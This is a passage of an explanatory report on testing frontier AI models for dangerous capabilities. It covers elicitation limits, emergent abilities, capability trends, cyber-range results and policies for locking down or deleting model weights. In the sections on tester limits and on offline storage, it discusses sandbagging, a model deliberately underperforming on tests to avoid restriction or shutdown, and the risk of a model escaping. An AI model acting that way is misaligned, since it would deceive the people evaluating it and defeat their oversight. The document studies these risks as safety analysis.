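An agent that runs out of computing time fails even if it was close to a solution. METR allowed 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. It didn't tell the agents about the limit, so METR could work out afterwards how they would have scored with a lower one. Success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. Any tester can make this check, but the result applies only to the agent program tested, and a better program might use more tokens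 productively.

Several of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed use at least 80 times as much computing per answer. A company would rarely pay for that across millions of customers. Someone who needs one dangerous answer could easily afford it, since a single use costs almost nothing compared with training. A tester has to pay the higher price for every task in the test and may use less computing per answer instead.

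Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model fails a task in all ten test attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts lower that limit to 3%. But an attacker who made a hundred attempts at a success rate of 3% would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

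An attacker who makes many attempts also has to recognise which one succeeded. A program can check in seconds whether an attack on a piece of software worked, so the attacker can quickly try again after a failure. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions might need weeks and scarce materials to find out whether the instructions were right. Allowing too few attempts is therefore probably a more serious flaw in a cybersecurity test than in a biological one.

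### Testers with less skill or time than later users

A test can miss a capability because the testers didn't try hard enough to find it, so Joseph wanted the researchers who are best at getting results out of a model to work on a company's dangerous-capability tests. The company also needs them to build its next model, and a developer that wants to release a product has a motive to stop testing early.

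When a test measures how much a model helps people, the participants may not have the skills or determination of a real attacker, as Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They also recommend testing the model as an independent agent, because an attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent, and it might be more capable than the attacker using the model through a chat window.

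Later users also have more time than testers, who have weeks. Users can study a model for as long as it remains available and can adopt methods published after its release. In May 2025, for example, the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown, remotely exploitable flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The example shows what a specialist could get out of a model that was already available, though not that OpenAI had underestimated o3.

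A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do so if it recognised a test and a high score would lead the developer to restrict it or shut it down. Goemans and colleagues considered late-2024 models very unlikely to be capable of this, but that judgement is now about two years old. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try to deceive their testers and fail, warning developers before stronger models succeeded, though he did not consider this certain. Unlike with the other causes, more effort from the tester may not help if the model can adapt to it.

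### The argument that no test sets an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, give a fuller version of Vaniver's point that a failed test is not proof of safety. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A test records what a model does with particular prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time.
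2. A success proves that the model has the ability. A failure may mean that it lacks the ability or that the conditions did not bring it out.
3. Better conditions, including methods that nobody has yet invented, can make a model succeed at tasks it previously failed.
4. No principled method can tell a tester that the conditions were the best possible.
5. A failed test therefore cannot establish the most that a model can do.

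This argument is hard to dispute if the aim is certainty. Naptime and the other studies support the claim that better conditions can change the result, and nobody has produced the method described as missing in the fourth step. But a developer deciding whether to strengthen its security needs only good evidence, not certainty. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failed test alone does not meet this lower standard either.

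That stronger claim depends on how much careful testers usually miss. Naptime supports it, since the same model went from 5% to 71% on one attempt. METR's effort to improve a finished GPT-4 is evidence against it, because considerable work raised the score by only eight points. The first result comes from a narrow cybersecurity test and the second from a mix of general tasks, so neither is a safe guide to a test of, say, biological weapons knowledge.

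Barnett and Thiergart point out another problem with tests that break a dangerous task into parts. Because a model can learn from material in its prompt, it might narrowly fail every part in the test but do well enough on all of them when a user supplies the right documents. Narrow failures are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

They also concede that the danger from misuse depends only on what people can get out of a model, which may be far less than everything it could do. This makes testing easier, because testers only have to bring out as much as other people could. The concession does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out.

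### Trying harder than an attacker would

If misuse is the concern, a developer can try to put more effort into the test than any likely attacker would. Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, build this idea into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In their example, the developer tries to show that a model could not raise someone without technical skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Limited elicitation may be enough for that kind of threat. For more sophisticated attackers, testers should keep revising their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work improves results little. Independent reviewers should then read the report and the records of individual runs.

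Testers start with an advantage over attackers because they have the weights, a version of the model without refusals and the ability to fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can probably outperform amateurs, but not that they can match a state, whose abilities are secret and hard to estimate. They add that an attacker who obtains the weights has essentially the same advantages as the testers. This makes the reasoning behind a capability threshold partly circular. The developer uses the test to justify weaker security for a model, but the test is a reliable guide to what attackers can do only if that security keeps the weights away from them.

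Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company does. To compensate when testing safeguards, the company gives its testers full knowledge of the safeguards or makes the safeguards easier to get past. Compensating is harder when testing a model's abilities, because a tester who already has the unrestricted model gains little from extra access. Testers would instead need more skill and time, which they lack.

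### Fine-tuning on the dangerous task

A tester can also train the model on examples of the task. This can remove refusals, teach the expected format and reveal knowledge that prompts missed. Goemans and colleagues treat this training as useful evidence that elicitation was adequate. They also expect it to work against sandbagging in most cases, since a model would need a sudden, large jump in ability to resist it.

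They list several ways it can fail. A state might have better training material, such as a private database of software flaws, and so get more out of the same model. The examples may show a method the model cannot learn, even though it could solve the task in another way the testers had not considered. The training may also fail to carry over to tasks outside the examples. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can supply examples of a task no human knows how to do, such as exploiting an undiscovered kind of flaw.

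Testers can train a model without human examples by rewarding its own successes, but the model has to succeed occasionally first. Joseph said that raising a success rate from 10% to 70% is often easier than raising it from 0% to 10%. This method is therefore hardest to use on a model that always fails, which is also the model that looks safest.

### Extrapolating from earlier models

A developer can compare a model's score with those of earlier and smaller models instead of relying on one test. A result far below the trend would suggest a fault in the test or deliberate underperformance by the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest this comparison as a check against abrupt jumps, and Shah and colleagues similarly rely on the assumption that general abilities will not jump while compute and research effort grow gradually. Particular dangerous abilities may not improve as smoothly.

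A smooth trend in test results can be too low. If every test understates the model's capability by the equivalent of a fivefold difference in effective compute, the points still form a line and the error doesn't show. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth in effective compute a year, the model would cross the threshold more than five months earlier than the trend indicates.

The error may also grow with model size. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more and that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. A trend line fitted to small models' scores would then be too shallow, and its prediction would be least accurate for the largest model, where the developer most needs it to be right.

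### Adding a margin for what the test missed

All the other responses leave some error, so most of these researchers also recommend a margin. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds to compensate for private training data and undisclosed methods. Bowen and colleagues would treat every result as a minimum and leave room above it. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment partly to inform such a margin. In METR's example protocol, the margin has to cover improvements the developer makes before the next test and improvements made by outsiders who might have stolen the weights.

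The available studies imply very different margins. METR's eight-point gain on a finished model was about a third of the gain it attributed to OpenAI's post-training. Davidson and colleagues found that single techniques were often equivalent to a 20-fold increase in effective compute. To cover a missed factor of 20 while testing at every fourfold rise in effective compute, a developer would need an 80-fold buffer. At the same rate of growth, its alarm would go off about fifteen months before the model became dangerous.

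## Whether capabilities jump or only appear to

A margin for missed ability protects a developer only if the model keeps roughly to its trend between tests. People often say that an AI ability has jumped, and they use the word for four different events:

- A model learns something that earlier models had not begun to learn, so its ability really does break from the trend.
- A model improves gradually, but the test gives credit only for complete success, so the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.
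- An ability follows a steep but steady trend, and the developer tests so rarely that two successive results lie far apart.
- Someone finds a better way to use an existing model, which then does more without any new pre-training.

A real break in learning is the clearest case of a discontinuous gain, which is a rise in ability much larger than expected from the earlier trend for the same added training. A model can pass a capability threshold between two tests in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. More frequent tests would deal with a steep trend, and a more finely graded test would reveal gradual improvement. But a real break could come the day after a test, however often the developer tests.

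### The argument over emergent abilities

The idea of a sudden jump in capability is usually called emergence, after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Overall performance improves predictably as models grow, but they concluded that extrapolating from smaller models can't predict emergent abilities. If that were true of dangerous abilities, a safety buffer based on past trends would be little more than a guess.

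A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced many of these abilities to the way researchers had scored the tests. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and its chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If a test requires an exact match on a five-digit answer, the model's chance of passing is roughly its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. That number stays close to zero while the underlying skill improves, then rises fast.

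They checked this explanation on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when scored on exact answers, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by how many digits were wrong. When the researchers added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers, though too rarely for a small test to detect.

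Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. Signs of emergence appeared on at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring measures, and two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough measure.

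The 92% figure shows only where the claims of emergence were concentrated. The researchers rescored actual outputs for just a few of the abilities, because most companies had not released the outputs. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 50 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is 60%.

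| Error rate per step | Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 99.4% | 73% |

Each row has half the error rate of the row above. If, for illustration, each halving takes a fourfold rise in effective compute, the rows correspond to successive tests under Anthropic's 2023 rules. At the first test, a developer who let the model try the whole attack 100 times would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes. Three tests later, the model completes the attack more than half the time, although its reliability per step has risen by less than nine percentage points.

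The model in this example follows a steady trend, yet it goes from almost harmless to dangerous within a few tests. Developers generally care about whole tasks, because an intruder who fails at step 49 may get nothing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point against the mirage argument in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, where they note that the measure people care about in many practical and policy settings may itself be all-or-nothing. Schaeffer's explanation therefore doesn't remove the danger of overshoot. It does help developers predict it, because they can score the individual steps, where improvement is visible early, and calculate when the model will be able to complete the whole task.

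The calculation is crude because it treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are. A model that notices a failed step and tries another route will do better than the table suggests, while one that cannot do a step at all will always fail. If a model manages 49 steps with 99% reliability and never manages the fiftieth, its average reliability is 97% but its chance of completing the attack is zero. Once it learns the missing step equally well, the average rises to 99% and the chance of completion to 60%. A developer using graded scores therefore has to watch the weakest step as well as the average.

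### Breaks that survive a smoother measure

Some apparent jumps remain when researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones. Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a test of common sense. On both tests, this probability stayed flat and then rose sharply. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several more tasks with jumps under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and translation from French into English.

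A smooth measure can mislead too, by showing progress where there is none. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises this objection to the Brier score, one of the measures under which Schaeffer and colleagues had found that apparent jumps disappeared. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts full confidence in the first option averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The score halves even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Gradual improvement of this kind could precede a real jump and make it look like part of a smooth trend.

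Most evidence of abrupt change inside a model comes from small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appeared together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had reorganised itself, since a quirk of one measure would not show up in the others. It is not known whether large models reorganise in the same way when they acquire a dangerous skill.

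Another possibility is that the break is real but its timing is partly luck. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a second training run would have turned out the same. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. For one task, they trained 200 models of each size on addition with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits.

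At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer sums and those that couldn't. The share of successful runs grew gradually as the models got bigger, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, so a researcher with one run at each size would probably have seen a jump. There was also a real minimum size. Models with a single layer never learned to handle longer sums, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models were deep or wide enough.

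Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this by resetting part of the final layers of Qwen2.5, an open language model, in 80 different random ways. They then trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group scoring 25% (the score for guessing) or higher. When the questions made up more than 20% of the mix, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. A model three times the size reached that level when the questions made up only 10%. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of error, and a statistical test showed that it was unlikely to be due to chance.

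These experiments are very different from a frontier model learning to make weapons. The split in Qwen2.5 was mostly between versions that had learned the multiple-choice format, a modest skill, and versions that had not. But if dangerous abilities behave similarly, a reassuring test of one model is weak evidence about the next model of the same size. A repeat training run would not have triggered Anthropic's fourfold rule, because its effective compute would be unchanged.

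### Predicting an ability that no model has shown

Once models have begun to succeed at a task, developers can often forecast how much better larger ones will be. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in compute. Forecasting is harder when every existing model still performs no better than chance, because flat scores contain no information about the scale at which performance will start to improve.

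Their solution was to fine-tune the models on the task. This brings forward the point at which a model begins to beat chance, and more training examples bring it forward further. They measured a model's general progress by its pre-training loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, and fitted a curve of the form

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which models start to succeed, and the other three quantities come from the data. Following the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models that have had no fine-tuning on the task.

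To test the method, they fitted the curve using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model. None of these checkpoints did appreciably better than chance with ordinary prompts. They then compared the forecasts with what the 7-billion and 13-billion versions could do. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true point, in the units they used to measure loss.

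They also withheld the more advanced checkpoints to find out how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts worked up to 4.3 times the compute ahead on MMLU and 3.9 times on school maths problems, but only 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common-sense questions. On the maths problems, one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed. The longest range is about equal to Anthropic's old fourfold interval between tests, the shortest is about half that, and none would have covered the sixfold buffer. These ranges are in raw training compute, so better training methods would reduce the warning they provide.

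The researchers also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS, which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, almost always failed. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and that the forecasts may not carry over to models built or trained differently.

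The method is designed to predict when a model will succeed with an ordinary prompt, but Anthropic's 2023 thresholds also counted what cheap fine-tuning could add. Under such thresholds, the relevant date is earlier, when a fine-tuned model first succeeds. A developer with such thresholds that waited for the forecast date would therefore be late by its own rules. The fine-tuning experiments would still be useful, because a success in one of them would show that the model had crossed the threshold.

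Variation between training runs makes forecasting harder still. Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast must estimate both the probability that a run acquires the ability and the performance of a run that does. Estimating that probability takes many runs of each size, which no developer can afford for its largest models.

Warning-sign evaluations are a simpler method of prediction, but they can fail even if a developer tests often. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the easier ability and the dangerous one may arrive together because both depend on a third ability, which leaves no warning period. This would happen in the example of the missing fiftieth step if the easier tasks all needed that step too.

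### Better methods for a model that already exists

Post-training enhancements can produce the same effect without a larger model. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, provides a recent example from a harmless field. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which discards its reasoning after each move, and the same model scored 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning.

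A plot of scores against release dates would show the higher figure as a leap between models, although more than a third of it came from the set-up. Barnett and Thiergart note that a better method can also raise the warning-sign ability and the dangerous ability at once.

### How far a steady trend goes between two tests

Even a steady trend can cross a threshold between tests if it is steep enough. The best-known measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

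METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days, using models since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) later recalculated the trend from METR's data at a stricter 80% success rate and got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). The newest figures come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week.

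The rise between two tests is 2 raised to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Rise in three months | Rise in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, January 2026) | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR's November update, reported by Faisal) | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 4 months (AISI, from METR's data) | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI's cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate) | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
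| 8 months (AISI's cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |

Suppose that a developer sets its threshold at tasks of 40 hours and measures its current model at 12 hours. With an 89-day doubling time, the best model six months later would handle tasks of about 50 hours, well past the threshold. With a four-month doubling time it would reach 34 hours and stay below. Whether a six-month limit is safe here depends on a difference between two published estimates of the same trend. (These factors describe task length, so they cannot be set directly against a buffer in effective compute.)

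The error in measuring a single model can matter even more. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At the lower end, the model would need three more doublings to reach 40 hours, which takes about a year at the four-month rate, while at the upper end it would already have passed 40 hours. The estimate was also double that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, whereas a four-month doubling time predicts a rise of about 1.4-fold over that period. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few harder ones to measure it against.

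The trend also varies with the kind of work. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks with automatic marking. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest.

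Naam's evidence is a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to every threshold, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because a program can usually check whether an attack worked. Developers can train models by rewarding success on such tasks, and such training has driven much of the recent progress in coding and maths.

### Faster in cybersecurity than in general

AISI measures cyber ability in a similar way to METR, using self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two models released after that, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed substantially above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

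The size of the excess is hard to measure. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite could not show where the model would start to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which holds the scores down. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

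AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges, show the change in models' ability to complete whole attacks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then received a later checkpoint of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. A developer that tests at releases could miss a gain like this, because it appeared in a later version of a model that AISI had just tested.

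Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol less than two months before GPT-6 Astra.

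This looks like the most abrupt jump in the public record, but the result is all-or-nothing, and tests of smaller tasks show a more gradual rise between the same two models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 94% to 100% on individual network-attack tasks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, while skill at evading detection hardly changed. On a test of taking apart compiled software, single-attempt success rose from 55.9% to 88.0%, according to OpenAI's own figures in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Gains of this size, compounded over a long attack, could turn consistent failure into consistent success. If the individual tasks were steps in such an attack, a model that succeeded at each step 94% of the time would complete 50 in a row only about 5% of the time.

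Some evidence does favour a real jump. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A record of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in each failed run would help settle the question. If it usually stopped near the end, gradual improvement would be enough to explain the result.

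Zero Energy was also easier than AISI had intended. A set-up error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, no human defenders were watching, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But Help Net Security reports that the median Astra run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's limit on its shorter tasks. That limit, which keeps results comparable across the long-term trend, would have stopped such a run near its start.

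General measures moved much less over the same period. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly above the trend, even though the period includes both models that had clearly exceeded AISI's trend.

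Both findings can be correct because an index of many abilities dilutes a surge in one of them. In a simple average of 20 fields, a field that finished 20 points above its trend would raise the average by one point. Epoch's index is more sophisticated, but it also summarises performance across many kinds of work. Progress also looks fastest on tasks like those in cyber, where software can check the result and small gains in reliability lead to large gains in success over a long attack. AISI's trend may overstate the difference somewhat, because its estimates become very uncertain when a model solves nearly every task.

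A developer that scheduled its cyber tests by a general index would therefore have seen no reason to test sooner in 2026. To catch a surge like this one, it would have to set a separate testing interval for each threshold, based on graded tests of the relevant skills, and shorten that interval as soon as those skills began improving faster than others.

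## Locking down or deleting the weights

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to lock down a model's weights immediately if it discovered during training that the model had passed a threshold. Its security chief, chief executive and others then had to meet to decide whether to delete the weights. The rule set no deadline for this decision and no level of danger at which deletion became mandatory.

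Anthropic hoped never to have to delete a model's weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin said he couldn't recall any condition for deletion in the policy and guessed that Anthropic was leaving it for higher levels of danger. Nick Joseph replied that, because of the safety buffer, the company would never train such a model, but he thought it would have to consider deletion if it trained one by accident. Deletion would therefore come up only after the buffer had failed, when the developer has the least reason to trust its estimate of how far the model is past the threshold.

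### How the deletion rule changed

By 2025 deletion had become a fallback that Anthropic had to use if other protections fell short. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, a company that could not immediately meet the required security standard had to work through these steps:

1. It could adopt interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. These had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard while being faster or simpler to set up.
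2. The chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy would approve the measures. They would share the plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.
3. If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic would delete the weights.

Anthropic expected to reach the third step rarely, and Anthropic kept the same wording in version 2.2.

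The 2023 rule made deletion depend on how dangerous the model was, whereas the 2025 rule made it depend on whether Anthropic could store the model safely. In principle, the 2025 rule could have required Anthropic to delete a model that no test had shown to be dangerous, because it could neither rule out the danger nor secure the weights.

The 2025 versions also barred Anthropic from training any model of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place. Otherwise the company could have deleted one model and immediately trained another like it.

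Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has neither the lockdown rule nor the deletion rule. It commits Anthropic to delaying development in some circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still take measures such as a pause whenever it thinks they are appropriate. Presumably it can still choose to delete weights too, but outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

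### What a lockdown does

A lockdown is quick only if the company already controls access tightly. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to remove standing access to the weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a hardware device. The access would then be temporary, with the fewest permissions possible. Researchers would mostly use tools that never exposed the weights directly. At a company with such a system, staff can lock down a model by stopping the training job, cancelling current permissions and refusing new ones. At a company without one, they first have to find out who has access.

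A lockdown gives the company time to decide, but it leaves the weights on networked machines and does nothing about copies already stolen. Staff should therefore check the access logs before deciding whether to delete the weights. If a thief already has the model, deleting the company's copies would not remove the danger, and it would make it harder for the company to find out what the thief can do with the model.

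### Finding every copy

A large training run leaves behind many copies of the weights. The company saves checkpoints throughout the run and may back them up elsewhere. Engineers make compressed versions that need less computing power. Testers fine-tune other versions, including one trained not to refuse requests, which would be the most useful to a thief. Even at its basic security level, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required strict protocols for copying weights and allowed storage only on approved, restricted systems. Without such controls, a company can't be sure that its list of copies is complete.

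Copies of the weights are harder to track down after a model is released. A cloud company that sells access to the model may hold the weights in its own data centres, and an outside evaluator may have a copy if the developer gave it more than remote access. In 2023 Anthropic said its contracts with distribution partners must require them to follow the same or similar safety measures. To delete a released model, a developer would also need the right to order partners to erase it and a way to check that they had. If the developer discovers the problem during training, the weights are probably stored in far fewer places.

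The developer must also decide which checkpoints to delete. If it deleted only those past the threshold, a little more training on one saved just before the crossing would recreate the dangerous model. It would therefore also have to delete any checkpoint that post-training with little compute could take past the threshold, and would be wise to delete or lock away some earlier ones.

Encryption can make deletion faster. If the company encrypted every copy from the start, it can make them all unreadable at once, including old backups, by destroying the keys. This doesn't work for a copy that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere.

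Other models may also have learned from the deleted one, because developers often train smaller models on a larger model's answers. The smaller model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to keep, for at least 30 days, the inputs and outputs of any model past its threshold, including outputs used in training. Such logs would help staff trace which models had learned from the dangerous one. Training a new model on the logs could also pass on the dangerous model's abilities, so the company would have to secure or erase them once the search was over. A smaller model may have acquired few of the dangerous abilities, so the developer would need to test it before deciding whether to delete it.

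Proving that weights have been deleted is harder than deleting them. A company can publish its inventory, show an auditor the destroyed drives and have executives sign statements, but none of this would reveal a copy that was never on the inventory. An auditor could still make a careless or dishonest deletion less likely. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin said he would feel more comfortable if an outside group with different incentives made such decisions. Joseph agreed, but said there were no established auditors whom everyone trusted to assess these models.

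### What survives deletion

After deleting the weights, the company still has its training data, code and training settings, and the staff who know how to use them. It can build the model again if it has the computers and the time.

Rebuilding a deleted model also takes less compute over time. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 2.8 a year, on top of its informal estimate of a factor of 3 a year for post-training. A year after deletion, the company could match the old model with about 36% of the original compute, or about 12% if the post-training gains applied in full. After two years, it would need about 13% or 1.4%. If the price of computing stayed the same, matching a model that cost $100 million to train, the figure Wiblin had heard for a frontier model in 2024, would cost $36 million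 or $12 million after one year.

How much protection deletion gives therefore depends on who wants the model. A terrorist group that could run a stolen file almost certainly could not train a frontier model, so deletion may deny it the ability for years. Deletion would only slow down a state with its own AI programme. The developer could rebuild the model whenever it chose to pay for the training. To keep others from rebuilding it, the developer also has to keep its training methods secret. In 2023, Anthropic planned to restrict knowledge of training techniques and settings to those who needed it, partly to keep dangerous models from spreading.

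### Alternatives to deletion

After the initial lockdown, a company can delete the weights, keep them encrypted and offline, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or try to train the dangerous ability out of the model.

| Response | Risk removed | Risk left | Main cost | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown on the company's network | Use by most staff | Theft through the network or by someone who still has access | Work on the model slows or stops | Yes, within hours |
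| Encrypted storage offline | Theft through the network; escape by the model | Theft of both the drives and the keys; a later decision to bring the model back | Research becomes slow and awkward | Yes |
| Deletion | Future theft of the copies destroyed | Missed or stolen copies; retraining | Loss of the model and the money spent on it | Only by retraining |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Risk from further work on the dangerous version | The later weights, until the company deletes or stores them; a second crossing | The training done since that checkpoint | Yes, if the company keeps the later weights |
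| Training the ability out | Some misuse of the edited model | Recovery of the ability; the original weights | Loss of related useful abilities | Often, by anyone able to fine-tune the model |

For offline storage, the company puts the encrypted weights on drives with no network connection and divides the key among several people in different places. A thief would need the drives and enough parts of the key. The model also cannot escape while it is inactive. The protection weakens each time staff bring the model back for research, since they must decrypt it and run it on powerful machines.

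Returning to an earlier checkpoint lets the company keep part of its investment. Under the 2023 rules, the last checkpoint tested before a routine test would have had a quarter of the current model's effective compute. If training methods had not changed during the run, going back to that checkpoint would discard three quarters of the compute used. The company could lose less by testing the checkpoints in between to find where the model crossed the threshold.

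The company should also retest the checkpoint it plans to return to, using better elicitation, in case that checkpoint was past the threshold too. Even if it wasn't, resuming the same training will take the model past the threshold again, so the company has to either pause training until the safeguards are ready or change the training data.

### Whether training can remove an ability

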